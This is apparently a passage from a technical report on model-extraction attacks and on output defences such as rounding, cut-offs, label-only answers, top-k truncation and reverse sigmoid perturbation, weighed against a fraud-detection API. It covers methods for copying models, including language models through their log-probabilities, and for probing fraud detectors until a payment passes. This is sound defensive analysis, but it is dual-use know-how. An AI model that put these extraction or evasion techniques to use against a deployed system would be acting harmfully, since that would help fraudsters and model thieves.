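The surrogates copied correct answers much better than errors. In the best case, the surrogate gave the correct answer on 98% of the images that the original had classified correctly, but it reproduced only 51% of the original's errors. The surrogate for another target reproduced only 21%. A surrogate can therefore agree with the original 97% of the time overall and still be a poor copy of its errors, which are what a fraudster looks for.

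Cryptographers have pursued a stricter goal, recovering a network's weights so precisely that the copy behaves identically. Early attacks needed exact logits. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports the first practical success with labels alone, but the method needs so much computation that it is limited to small networks. Later work claimed that the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this for deep networks, because the attack may have to observe a neuron switching on or off to recover its weights, and such switches become exponentially harder to observe as networks get deeper.

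### Fraud models and other models for tabular data

There is little evidence on fraud models. Many of them are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees and convert the total into a score. In principle, scores should help a copier of such a model a great deal. If the copier gradually changes one feature, the score can jump each time that feature crosses a threshold in any of the trees, but the label changes only if the score crosses 50%. None of the experiments above measured this advantage on boosted trees. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that combinations of many trees would be harder to copy than single trees, but they didn't test any.

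*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It tested an attack that copied five types of model on six public tabular datasets, none of which concerned fraud. The models included single decision trees and random forests, but not boosted trees, which combine many trees as random forests do. With 1,000 queries, the attack reached 91% agreement with a random forest that distinguished 17 crops, and 73% with one that recognised handwritten digits. Agreement with a single decision tree on the digits was only 50%.

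Although the API returned scores, the copier trained the surrogate on labels and used the scores only to filter an initial batch of at most 15 queries. So labels can be enough for a fairly good copy of some random forests, but this copier also had the advantage of knowing the type of model and having sample inputs from the same source as the model's training data.

Realistic inputs are harder to get for card payments than for photos. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) considers fraud datasets difficult for an attacker to acquire, especially with labels. Someone copying an image model without data can train a generator to invent useful queries. *TabKD* (2026) cautions that this may not work well enough for tabular data, because the features have different types and tree ensembles have no gradients for the generator to follow.

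Explanations can reveal more than scores do. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as "we would have approved this payment if the amount had been below $300". *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, lists a study on security data in which counterfactuals produced better copies of boosted trees and neural networks than predictions alone. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, prove that their algorithms can reconstruct decision trees, random forests and boosted trees perfectly. But Magara and colleagues point out that this attack needs the nearest counterfactual within a region that the attacker specifies, which deployed services rarely offer. An operator that alters its scores should still check what its explanations reveal.

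### Copying language models through their text

Changing confidence scores offers no protection when the copier wants the text a language model writes, because the copier can train another model on the prompts and replies, and the provider has to keep the replies intact for paying customers. The campaigns against Claude that Anthropic reported are therefore a poor guide to what a score defence could prevent. In *Caliber*, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the documented campaigns increasingly target language models, while most of their own tests use image classifiers. They leave freely written text to future work.

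Confidence scores do help someone copy a language model if its API returns them for a fixed set of answers. Wang and colleagues sent 12,042 multiple-choice questions to Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and trained smaller models on its scores for the answer letters. The smallest improved from 44.1% to 51.1% accuracy on new questions. A language model that classifies payment messages as suspicious or harmless would expose the same kind of information.

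### Evading a fraud model without copying it

A fraudster doesn't need a copy of the whole model if he can find one kind of payment that passes. Tramèr and colleagues note that both theory and practice suggest evasion is easier than extraction. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes evasion as a particularly critical risk in fraud detection.

Probing a live fraud system is risky, though. Lunghi and colleagues point out that an attacker can usually test an image classifier many times before the real attack, whereas each of a fraudster's tests is itself an attempted fraud. He may also lose the card if a payment is declined. He can choose the amount, but he usually doesn't know the features the system calculates from the card's and terminal's past payments. But his payments don't have to look normal to a person, because investigators see only the few most suspicious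 ones.

The researchers simulated a fraudster who learned only whether each payment passed. Their program, FRAUD-RLA, used reinforcement learning to repeat successful choices more often in later attempts. The table shows the share of fraudulent payments that passed.

| Detector and attacker's knowledge | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, simulated payments, attacker controls every feature | 15% | 37% | 75% |
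| Random forest, simulated payments, card and terminal history unknown | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network, simulated payments, card and terminal history unknown | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Random forest, real European payments, half of the features unknown | 76% | 86% | 89% |

So a fraudster can succeed without any scores, but the result depends heavily on the detector. When the history was unknown, the random forest stopped most of the simulated payments, even though it missed 18% of ordinary frauds in its own test. The neural network stopped almost none. A success rate of 15% also means 255 declined payments in the first 300 attempts, and few fraudsters could sustain that if they lost a card with each decline. Half of the payments in each dataset were fraudulent, so the detectors may have behaved differently from ones that see very little fraud.

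*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) studies an attacker with the same accept-or-reject feedback and a limited number of probes. Probing is worthwhile only if the attacker can then send many more attacks than the number of probes he used. Online applications may be easier to probe than card payments, because a rejected applicant doesn't lose a stolen card. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports that an attack using only the model's decisions succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model tested on credit-card applications, including the boosted-tree models XGBoost and CatBoost.

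Scores should shorten a fraudster's search for a payment that the bank will approve. Suppose he keeps changing the details of a $400 payment, and its score falls from 60% to 17.7%, then to 4% and finally to 1.4%. If he sees the scores, he knows after each attempt that the change helped. If he sees only the decisions of a bank with a threshold of 3.45%, he gets three identical declines before the first approval. The API's top label would mislead him, because it changes to "legitimate" at 17.7%, while the bank still declines the payment. Lunghi and colleagues did not test a fraudster who sees scores, so their results don't measure how many fewer attempts he would need.

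Seeing a vendor's scores also requires access to its API, for example through the fraudster's own merchant account or a merchant's stolen login. Someone who tries stolen cards at a checkout learns only whether the payment went through. Altering the returned scores can hinder a fraudster with API access, but he can still learn from the bank's approvals and declines at the checkout.

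## Rounding, cut-offs and label-only answers

The simplest defences return the same score for many different clean scores. An API that rounds to two decimal places returns 4% for every clean score between 3.5% and 4.5%, so neither a copier nor a bank can tell those payments apart. Cutting off low scores and returning only labels work the same way but merge far more scores. None of these methods uses randomness, so a copier gains nothing by sending the same payment twice.

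The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox implements rounding as Rounded, cut-offs as HighConfidence and label-only answers as ClassLabels. Rounded keeps three decimal places by default, so scores from 0 to 1 change in steps of 0.1 percentage points. HighConfidence has a default cut-off of 0.25, which the documentation describes as the minimal value for a returned output. The documentation doesn't specify what replaces a lower score, so the examples below assume that it becomes zero and the other scores stay the same. By default, all three defences act only on predictions and not during training, so an operator can add or remove them without changing the model. Oliynyk and colleagues list label-only answers among the "basic" defences, meaning those that are based on a simple idea and easy to implement.

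### The five payments under each defence

Suppose the API returns only the fraud score and the bank uses it as given. The table shows what the bank receives for the five $400 payments. It should decline any payment with a fraud risk above 3.45%.

| Clean score | Rounded, three decimals | Rounded, one decimal | Cut-off at 0.25 | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Legitimate |
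| 1.4% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | Legitimate |
| 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | Legitimate |
| 17.7% | 17.7% | 20% | 0% | Legitimate |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Fraud |
| Extra cost of wrong decisions | $0 | $2.40 | $64.40 | $64.40 |

Three decimals change no decision. One decimal turns the 4% score into zero, so the bank accepts a payment it should have declined and loses $2.40 on average. The cut-off also removes the 17.7% score, which costs another $62. Labels lead to the same four approvals and one decline, and the average cost of the five payments rises from $38.67 to $103.06. Declining all five without consulting the API would have cost $62.53. (Risky payments are much more common among these five than in a real stream, where declining everything would be ruinous.)

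Rounding reverses a decision only if the bank's threshold lies between the clean score and the returned one. A wrong decision costs (c_FP + c_FN) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, and that distance can't exceed half a rounding step. For a $400 payment, the loss is at most 22 cents with three decimals and $2.18 with two. With one decimal, the formula gives a limit of $21.75, but the actual maximum is $6.75 because only scores between the 3.45% threshold and 5% are rounded to the wrong side of it.

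The same rounding does more harm on larger payments. The threshold for a $2,000 payment is 0.74%, and rounding to one decimal turns every score between 0.74% and 5% into zero. Accepting a $2,000 payment with a 4% chance of fraud costs $66.40 more than declining it, compared with $2.40 for a $400 payment with the same risk. The 0.25 cut-off is harmless only for payments below $25, because only those have thresholds above 25%. Unlike labels, it preserves the scores above 25%, but a bank deciding on $400 payments has no use for that extra detail.

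Oliynyk and colleagues warn that preventive defences generally harm legitimate users, for example by reducing accuracy. The bank's losses here arise even though accuracy does not change.

Even rounding scores to three decimals can distort a forecast. Suppose a bank has 10,000 payments of $400, of which 9,000 have a fraud score of 0.04% and 1,000 have a score of 1.64%. The unrounded scores predict 20 frauds and, at $420 each, a loss of $8,400. After rounding, the scores are 0% and 1.6%, and the forecast falls to $6,720. The bank would accept all of these payments either way, so its decisions wouldn't reveal the $1,680 difference. Scores of zero also cause problems for a bank that feeds log-odds into its own fraud model, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and investigators can't rank payments that all score zero.

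An operator could instead move the threshold for the "fraud" label. If the API answered "fraud" above 3.45% rather than 50%, a bank that handled only $400 payments would lose nothing. But a merchant with $60 payments would need a threshold of 15.8%, and most customers handle many different amounts. The API could let each customer send a threshold with each payment, but a copier could then find the score by sending the same payment with different thresholds. Ten such queries, each halving the remaining range, locate a score to within 0.1 percentage points. To prevent this, the operator would have to fix the thresholds for each account or detect the repeated payments.

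### When the API returns both scores

A cut-off hides nothing if the API returns a score for each of two classes. For the 4% payment, the model computes 96% for "legitimate" and 4% for "fraud". HighConfidence removes the 4% and leaves the 96%, but the two scores add up to 100%, so anyone can find the missing one by subtraction.

The same subtraction works for all five payments and for any cut-off up to 50%, because two scores that add up to 100% can't both be below 50%. With a cut-off of 70%, the API would return two zeros for the 60% payment but still reveal every fraud score below 30%, and those are the scores a fraud team needs most and a fraudster would most like to see.

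This is the worst outcome for an operator, because a bank whose software reads only the fraud score receives zero and approves the 17.7% payment, while a copier who looks at both scores loses no information. Rescaling the remaining scores to add up to 100% would stop the copier from recovering the fraud score, since the API would then return 100% for "legitimate" in the first four cases, but honest customers couldn't recover it either.

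Jagielski and colleagues distinguish APIs that return the top label with its score, those that return the k highest scores, and those that return all scores. For a two-class model, these are equivalent. An answer of "legitimate, 96%" implies a fraud score of 4%, so withholding the second score hides no information.

With three or more classes, a cut-off can hide information. Suppose a model gives a payment 90% for "legitimate", 6% for "stolen card" and 4% for "false dispute by the customer". After the cut-off, the recipient sees only the 90% and can work out that the other two scores add up to 10%, but not how that 10% is split. A bank that only wants to know whether something is wrong can still use this answer. With five or more classes, every score can fall below the 25% cut-off, and the API then returns only zeros, with no top label.

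Rounding can also hide which class scored highest. If a payment scores 0.52 for fraud and 0.48 for not fraud, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.5 for both. An operator who rounds this coarsely should return the label separately.

### Rounding rare events

Rounding to a fixed number of decimals limits the absolute error, but a fraud team needs a small relative error. Rounding to three decimals turns every score from 0.05% to 0.15% into 0.1%, although the riskiest of those payments are three times as likely to be fraudulent as the safest. Scores from 90.05% to 90.15% also become one value, but the difference in risk between them is negligible.

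If a false decline again costs $15 and a missed fraud costs the amount plus $20, the threshold for declining a $30,000 bank transfer is 15/30,035, or about 0.05%. Rounding scores to three decimals does almost no harm here, but only because 0.05% happens to be the point at which scores start to round up to 0.1%. The threshold for a $100,000 transfer is 0.015%. Rounding turns a score of 0.04% into zero, so the bank accepts the transfer, which on average costs it $25 more than declining.

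Two decimals are too coarse for the $30,000 transfer as well. Every score below 0.5% rounds to zero, even those nearly ten times the threshold. Accepting a transfer with a 0.4% chance of fraud costs, on average, $105 more than declining it.

An operator can avoid much of this loss by rounding the log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), instead of the probability. Rounding log-odds in steps of h changes the odds of fraud by at most a factor of exp(h/2) in either direction, whether the score is 0.01% or 60%. Rounding log-odds to the nearest even number from −10 to 10 allows 11 answers, the same number as rounding the probability to one decimal place.

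| Clean score | Rounded to one decimal | Log-odds | Rounded log-odds | Converted back to a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | −9.21 | −10 | 0.005% |
| 1.4% | 0% | −4.25 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4% | 0% | −3.18 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 17.7% | 20% | −1.54 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 0 | 50% |

For the five $400 payments, both methods cost $2.40, because they both put the 4% payment below the threshold. For five $30,000 transfers with the same scores, one-decimal rounding makes the bank accept the transfers with 1.4% and 4% chances of fraud, which costs about $1,592, while rounded log-odds cause no wrong decisions.

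With log-odds rounding, the expected loss from a reversed decision also has a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the payment. A bank minimises its expected cost by declining when the odds of fraud exceed c_FP/c_FN. If rounding in steps of h reverses a decision, the unrounded odds must be within a factor of exp(h/2) of that threshold, so the wrong choice has at most exp(h/2) times the expected cost of the right one. The extra expected cost can't exceed c_FP × (exp(h/2) − 1). With steps of 0.5 and a false decline that costs $15, the limit is $4.26 for both a $400 payment and a $100,000 transfer.

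Keeping a fixed number of significant figures has a similar effect on low scores. Rounded to one significant figure, the five scores become 0.01%, 1%, 4%, 20% and 60%, and the bank makes the right decision on all five for both $400 payments and $30,000 transfers.

Rounded log-odds also help the copier, because they still distinguish a very safe payment from a slightly risky one, whereas one-decimal rounding returns zero for nearly every payment. None of the experiments below tested log-odds rounding against a copier. The closest is *FaceLeaks* (2020), which rounded scores to one significant figure, but its attacks tried to infer private information from face-recognition models, not to copy them. The rounding had no effect on the attacks, whose AUROCs stayed at 0.70, 0.68 and 0.62 for the three kinds of output tested.

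### How much rounding hinders a copier

Rounding interferes most directly with a copier who solves for a model's weights. A copier could solve the logistic regression with two yes-or-no features from three queries, which return scores of 1.4%, 4% and 17.7%. Rounding these probabilities to two decimals changes them to 1%, 4% and 18%, so the copier calculates a weight of 1.42 for a foreign card instead of 1.08, and 3.08 for a new device instead of 2.72. The copy gives a payment with both features a 48% chance of fraud, while the original gives it 39%. Rounding to one decimal turns two of the three scores into zero, and the equations then have no finite solution.

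Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks on multi-class logistic regressions with the scores rounded to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals did not change how often the copies' labels matched the originals'. BigML's existing rounding to five decimals therefore gave these models no protection, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but the attack still did far better than the best label-only one. The toolbox's default of three decimals is therefore a mild defence against this kind of copying.

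Rounding makes a decision tree's leaves harder to tell apart when it gives them the same score, but its effect varied between trees. For two of them, which modelled tax patterns and the importance of emails, the attack worked as well as before until the scores were rounded to two decimals. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on the other classification trees. Rounding the confidence scores had no effect on regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class, because each leaf in those models had its own prediction. Tramèr and colleagues note that an operator could round the predictions too, but that this might harm customers more.

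Rounding protects logistic regression less than these tests suggest if the copier adapts to it. Suppose an API rounds scores to one decimal and the copier can vary a feature continuously, such as the payment amount. When he finds the amount at which the returned score changes from 0% to 10%, he knows the unrounded score there is exactly 5%, which gives him an exact equation for the weights. Finding each such point takes about as many queries as finding a point on the boundary between two labels. But one-decimal scores change at ten known values instead of one, so he can recover the weights in full, not just up to a common factor.

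*AUTOLYCUS* (2023), a study of copying models through their explanations, describes rounding as intuitively effective against attacks that solve for a model's boundaries deterministically. Rounding should hinder an attacker less if they train a surrogate on thousands of answers, because the surrogate does not depend on any single answer being exact.

In fraud detection, however, coarse rounding can remove most of the information in those answers. In the U.S. Bank simulation, 0.11% of payments were fraudulent. If scores are calibrated, at most 2.2% of such payments can score 5% or more, so rounding to one decimal place would return zero for at least 97.8%. Both a copier and the bank would learn very little from each zero, but the bank would still have to approve or decline the payment.

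The strictest kind of model copying recovers a neural network's exact weights. Rounding hides the small changes in output that attackers use to find where a neuron switches on or off. But *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) points out that attackers have also recovered weights from labels alone, so limiting output precision does not generally prevent this kind of copying.

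Label-only answers give the most protection of these methods, but they don't stop a copier. They force him to send more queries, four times as many in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Lee and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues also copied support-vector machines, which are classifiers with no class probabilities to withhold. Their copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs after about 2,050 queries on average. If the operator converts the customer's raw data into features itself, a copier can't choose the feature values freely and so can't search for the boundary between labels. However, in Tramèr and colleagues' tests on linear models, retraining a surrogate on inputs it was uncertain about worked about equally well with raw data.

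Tramèr and colleagues also suggest refusing incomplete queries, which had helped them copy decision trees and work out how Amazon prepared its data. Refusing these queries does not affect a customer who always sends complete payment details, whereas removing the scores affects every customer who uses them.

### Top-k truncation and language models

When a model has many classes, an operator can return only the k highest scores. This hides the pattern among the lower scores, which helps a surrogate most. *ADS-C* (2026) cites an experiment in which destroying that pattern removed most of the advantage of training on scores instead of labels. A two-class fraud model has only one lower score, and therefore no such pattern, so truncation gives it no protection of this kind.

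*FaceLeaks* tested truncation as a defence against its own inference attacks. When the API returned only some of the scores, the attacker either used only those classes or set the missing scores to zero. Truncation was partly successful, but inference remained possible.

Language models are the extreme case because they compute a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens (words and word fragments). Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, reported that OpenAI's API returned only the top 2% of these probabilities and AI21 Studio's only the top 0.03%. They called this a rudimentary defence against copying that harmed honest users and made it harder for outsiders to examine the models.

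*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) describes production APIs as typically returning the log-probabilities of only the top 5 or 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the top 20 tokens are only 0.02% of the values but often hold nearly all of the probability, so the share of values returned is a poor measure of how much an API conceals.

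Suppose an API returns only the five most likely tokens, with probabilities of 96%, 1.9%, 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.3%. These add up to 99.2%, so all the other tokens share the remaining 0.8%, and none of them can exceed 0.3%. A copier knows only that the full distribution is one of those that satisfy these limits. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* analyses this kind of truncation and derives a lower bound on the error in reconstructing the distribution. It also notes that earlier theoretical results on efficient copying assumed access to all the probabilities, which most real APIs don't provide.

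However, a poorer reconstruction does not guarantee a less capable surrogate. The paper tests the transfer of skills separately because a copier can match the original's probabilities more closely without gaining more of its abilities, and the reverse. An operator who measures only how well truncation hides the probabilities could therefore misjudge how well it protects the model's abilities.

The effect of truncation on a bank depends on whether the answer it needs is in the returned list. Suppose the bank asks a language model to classify payment messages as "harmless" or "suspicious", and "suspicious" is not among the five tokens above. The bank then knows only that the probability of "suspicious" is between 0% and 0.3%. If that probability were a calibrated chance of fraud, the bank could accept a $400 payment, because the whole range is below the 3.45% threshold. It couldn't decide on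 a $30,000 transfer, because the 0.05% threshold is inside the range.

The bank can often avoid this by telling the model to answer with one of two letters. If both letters are among the top five tokens, the bank can divide the probability of the one that means "suspicious" by the sum of both probabilities. Truncation then hinders neither the bank nor a copier. The same is true of a specialised classifier with at most five possible answers, each a single token.

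Some uses have no such workaround. A bank might want to flag payment messages that are unusual for a customer's line of business, for instance by checking the probability a language model assigns to each word. The words that make a message unusual are the least likely to be among the top 20, so the API withholds the probabilities the bank needs most, unless it also reports them for text the bank supplies. Truncation also prevents an outside auditor from measuring exactly how a new version of a model has changed the probabilities of rare answers.

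## Reverse sigmoid perturbation

Lee and colleagues at IBM Research proposed reverse sigmoid perturbation in 2018 as an extra layer at the end of a neural network. They wanted the API to keep returning scores that were meaningful to customers, but to make a surrogate model trained on those scores so inaccurate that the copier would do better to use only the labels. The method can return the same score for a payment with almost no chance of fraud and one with a 17.7% chance. When an API rounds its scores instead, a bank knows that payments returned as 4% all have risks near 4%.

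### From clean score to returned score

Someone training a surrogate adjusts it to reduce a loss, which measures how far its scores are from the API's answers. Lee and colleagues imagined a surrogate that had already copied the model perfectly and looked for the answers that would give it the highest loss. The answers also had to add up to 1, keep the top label and change by an amount the operator could control. The loss is highest when the API lowers the top score and raises the others by as much as these limits allow. That would leave customers with almost no information, so the researchers made the change gradual, depending on how confident the model is:

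returned score = α × [y − β × (s(γ × logit(y)) − ½)]

Here y is the clean score, s is the sigmoid function and logit(y) is ln(y / (1 − y)). The method is named after the subtracted term, an upside-down sigmoid curve.

For the 4% payment with β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the logit is −3.18, and multiplying it by γ gives −0.318. The sigmoid of −0.318 is 0.421, which is 0.079 below one half. Subtracting −0.079 from 0.04 gives 0.119, so the API returns 11.9%.

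The operator chooses β and γ. Before rescaling, a score can change by at most β/2, and γ determines how quickly the change approaches that limit as the model becomes more confident. The factor α rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. With two classes, α is always 1 because the two logits are equal and opposite, so the changes to the fraud and legitimate scores cancel out.

With more classes, rescaling causes much of the drop in the top score. Suppose a model that recognises ten digits gives one of them 99.1% and each of the others 0.1%. With the same β and γ, the formula changes these to 0.876 and 0.167 before rescaling. The ten scores then add up to 2.38, so α is 0.42, and the API returns 37% for the top digit and 7% for each of the others.

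### Why the top label usually survives

With two classes, the label stays the same whenever β is at most 1 and β × γ is below 1, because the formula then moves every score towards 50% but never across it. If β × γ is above 1, scores close to 50% cross to the other side. If β is above 1, a payment with a clean score close enough to zero is labelled as fraud.

With more classes, the same conditions protect the label only if the top score is above 50%. Suppose the top class has a score of 30% and a second class has a score of one in ten million. With β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perturbation changes these to 0.321 and 0.334 before rescaling, so the second class becomes the top label.

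The defence also changed predicted labels in practice. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the defended model agreed with the original on only 85% of the test photos, though its accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. Lee and colleagues note that the defence tends to keep the label when one class dominates.

### Why two clean scores share one returned score

As a payment's clean score falls towards zero, the formula adds more and more to it. At first the clean score falls faster than the addition grows, so the returned score falls too. Below a certain point the addition grows faster, and the returned score rises again. The turning point is where

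y(1 − y) = β × γ × s(γ × logit(y)) × (1 − s(γ × logit(y)))

With β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the API's lowest returned score is 11.6%, for a clean score of about 2.5%. Below 2.5%, safer payments get higher scores. A payment with a one-in-100,000 chance of fraud gets 26%, while one with a 20% chance gets 23%. The order also reverses near 100%.

Lee and colleagues wanted these humps because they make it impossible to recover a clean score from its returned score alone. With two classes and β = 1, every returned score between 11.6% and 50% could come from either of two clean scores. A vector of K returned scores could therefore come from as many as 2^K combinations of clean scores, but a two-class API has only two candidates because the fraud score determines the legitimate one.

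### The five payments at the toolbox's default settings

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox sets β to 1 and γ to 0.1 by default, although its documentation describes γ as specific to the dataset and model. The table applies the formula to the five $400 payments, so its values are calculated rather than taken from a working fraud system.

| Clean score | Returned score | Top label | Cheaper decision | Bank's decision at 3.45% |
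|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 21.5% | Legitimate | Accept | Decline |
| 1.4% | 11.9% | Legitimate | Accept | Decline |
| 4% | 11.9% | Legitimate | Decline | Decline |
| 17.7% | 21.5% | Legitimate | Decline | Decline |
| 60% | 59.0% | Fraud | Decline | Decline |

A bank that keeps its 3.45% threshold declines every $400 payment, because no returned score is below 11.6%. The perturbation makes no difference to a customer who reads only the top label.

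The two wrong declines cost $23.87 on average, less than the $64.40 lost with label-only answers, but only because most of the five payments are risky. If a bank instead received 10,000 payments of $400 with a fraud rate of 0.11%, as in the U.S. Bank simulation, accepting them all would cost $4,620 in fraud, and following calibrated top labels would cost no more than that on average. Declining them all would cost about $150,000. Reverse sigmoid scores, taken at face value, would therefore be far worse for this bank than no scores.

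The bank would probably notice within minutes that it was declining everything. A merchant with $60 payments might take longer to notice a problem. Its threshold is 15.8%, so it would accept the payments with 1.4% and 4% chances of fraud and decline the one with a 0.01% chance. It would decline every $60 payment with a clean score below about 0.15%, which probably includes most payments from good customers.

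The perturbation also distorts rankings and forecasts. Investigators who check the highest-scoring payments would find some of the safest ones near the top of their queue. The finance team's loss forecast for 10,000 payments would rise from $8,400 to more than $485,000.

The 0.01% and 17.7% payments share a score, so resetting the threshold can't separate them. Declining them costs $14.96 on each safe payment, and accepting them costs $62 on each risky one. Safe payments are usually much more common, so the bank would probably accept both kinds.

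The distortion can also mislead a copier who treats the scores as accurate. The three queries that revealed the weights of the two-feature fraud model would now return 11.9%, 11.9% and 21.5%. From these, the copier would infer a weight of 0 for a foreign card and 0.71 for a new device, when the true weights are 1.08 and 2.72. However, he could discover that something is wrong with a fourth query, for a payment with both features, because his copy gives it a 21.5% chance of fraud and the API returns 40%.

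### Smaller values of β

An operator can shrink the distortion by lowering β. *QUEEN* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, tested reverse sigmoid with both parameters at 0.2. The next table compares those values with the toolbox's defaults and two milder settings.

| Clean score | β = 1, γ = 0.1 | β = 0.2, γ = 0.2 | β = 0.2, γ = 0.1 | β = 0.1, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 21.5% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
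| 1.4% | 11.9% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 4% | 11.9% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 17.7% | 21.5% | 19.2% | 18.5% | 18.1% |
| 60% | 59.0% | 59.6% | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| Lowest score the API can return | 11.6% | 5.3% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Bank declines every payment above about | $95 | $250 | $451 | $846 |

Only the mildest setting leads to the right decision on all five $400 payments. Even at that setting, the bank would wrongly decline $400 payments with clean scores between about 2.5% and 3.45%, though each mistake would cost less than $4. It would also decline every $2,000 payment, because the threshold for those is 0.74% and the API never returns a score below 1.7%.

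A smaller β also hinders a copier less, because fewer returned scores are ambiguous. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, only returned scores between 1.7% and 5%, and their counterparts near 100%, could have come from two different clean scores. A returned score of 18.1% is outside these ranges, so anyone who knows the settings can convert it back to 17.7%.

In the *QUEEN* experiments, the copier sent 50,000 photos to a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained a surrogate directly on the returned scores. The surrogate reached 87.4% accuracy without a defence, 85.3% with reverse sigmoid and 83.8% when the classifier returned only labels. *QUEEN* used the reverse sigmoid settings that distorted the scores most without reducing the classifier's own accuracy of 92.7%. In a two-class fraud API, the same settings would make the bank decline all five payments. Results from an image classifier can't show how much protection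 a fraud model would get, but a two-point drop in the copy's accuracy is too small to justify that much damage.

### The original experiments

Lee and colleagues tested their defence on five image collections and IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The copier knew the model's design, had data similar to the model's training data and sent 19,200 queries. For each dataset, the researchers searched a grid of parameters for the setting that kept the scores most similar to the originals while reducing the copy's accuracy by at least 20%. If no setting achieved that, they took the one with the largest reduction.

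In the table, mean absolute error is the average change in a score across all classes. KL divergence also measures the difference between the clean and returned scores, and is zero when they match.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy, original / defended | Accuracy of the copy | Mean absolute error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 99% / 99% | 68% | 0.17 | 3.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 87% / 87% | 66% | 0.16 | 1.72 |
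| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 10 | 75% / 73% | 36% | 0.48 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 100 | 43% / 43% | 2% | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| STL-10 (photos) | 10 | 51% / 51% | 31% | 0.16 | 2.20 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 81% / 81% | 60% | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Reverse sigmoid perturbation reduced the IMDB copy's agreement with the original model from 84% of reviews to 60%, where guessing would achieve about 50%. Random noise that kept the classes in order was less effective, leaving agreement at 76% on IMDB and 95% on Fashion-MNIST, where reverse sigmoid reduced it to 70%. These figures apply to an attacker who trains on the scores as given. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who used only the top labels reached 78% agreement, compared with 40% for one who trained on the scores, but needed about four times as many queries as an attacker with clean scores.

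The defence also worked better on more accurate models. Lee and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks, and the copy of the most accurate one was 37 percentage points less accurate than the defended original. For the least accurate, which was right only 24% of the time, the gap was one point. They attribute this to the formula changing confident scores most. Fraud models are confident about nearly all legitimate payments, so the scores for those payments would change most.

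### Are decisions unlikely to change?

The researchers report that the mean absolute error was below 0.2 on most datasets. They accept that confident predictions can change more, but say that in those cases "the decision is unlikely to be affected in many applications".

With ten classes, the average error can't exceed 0.2, because two sets of scores that each add up to 1 can differ by at most 2 in total. An error below 0.2 therefore doesn't show that the returned scores are close to the originals. The 0.17 reported for MNIST is near the maximum, and implies that a digit the model recognised with near certainty typically came back with a score of roughly 15%, just ahead of the other nine. The 0.02 reported for CIFAR-100 equals the maximum for 100 classes. The 0.48 reported for CIFAR-10 is impossible under the paper's own definition, so it must be a mistake or a different measure.

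IMDB is the only dataset that, like a fraud model, has two classes, so its figures are easier to interpret. The defence moved scores by an average of 39 percentage points, which requires β to be at least about 0.78. A clean score can be at most 50 points from 50%, and the defence left the labels unchanged, so the returned scores were on average no more than about 11 points from 50%. A review that the model scored as 95% likely to be positive might come back at 56%.

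The returned scores can still be used to tell whether a review is positive, but they don't work for a website that automatically publishes reviews scoring above 80% and sends the rest to a moderator. Fewer than 40% of the returned scores could have been above 80% or below 20%, however confident the model was.

In fraud detection, the remark is wrong for the cases it was meant to cover. The model is most confident about the safest payments, and a bank would start to decline those. A change of 39 points would turn a score near zero into about 39%, well above the threshold for declining almost any payment. The grid search favoured settings that changed the scores less, so the milder settings tested on IMDB presumably fell short of the target. This suggests that the choice of parameters was not just careless.

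### How much distortion the protection needs

Mazeika and colleagues tested reverse sigmoid again in 2022, when they introduced a competing defence that steers the surrogate's training. They limited the average L1 distance over the copier's queries. The L1 distance for a query is the sum of the absolute changes across all classes. With two classes, an L1 distance of 0.5 means the fraud score changes by 25 percentage points.

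The copier's error rates below are for models trained on the returned scores. CUB200 contains photos of 200 bird species. The last column shows a simple alternative that mixes the clean scores with a randomly chosen wrong answer.

| Model copied and copier's photos | No defence | Reverse sigmoid, L1 0.1 | L1 0.2 | L1 0.5 | Random wrong answer, L1 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar photos | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
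| CIFAR-100, similar photos | 35.5% | 36.3% | 36.8% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| CUB200, similar photos | 40.3% | 41.2% | 42.6% | 45.9% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated photos | 10.2% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
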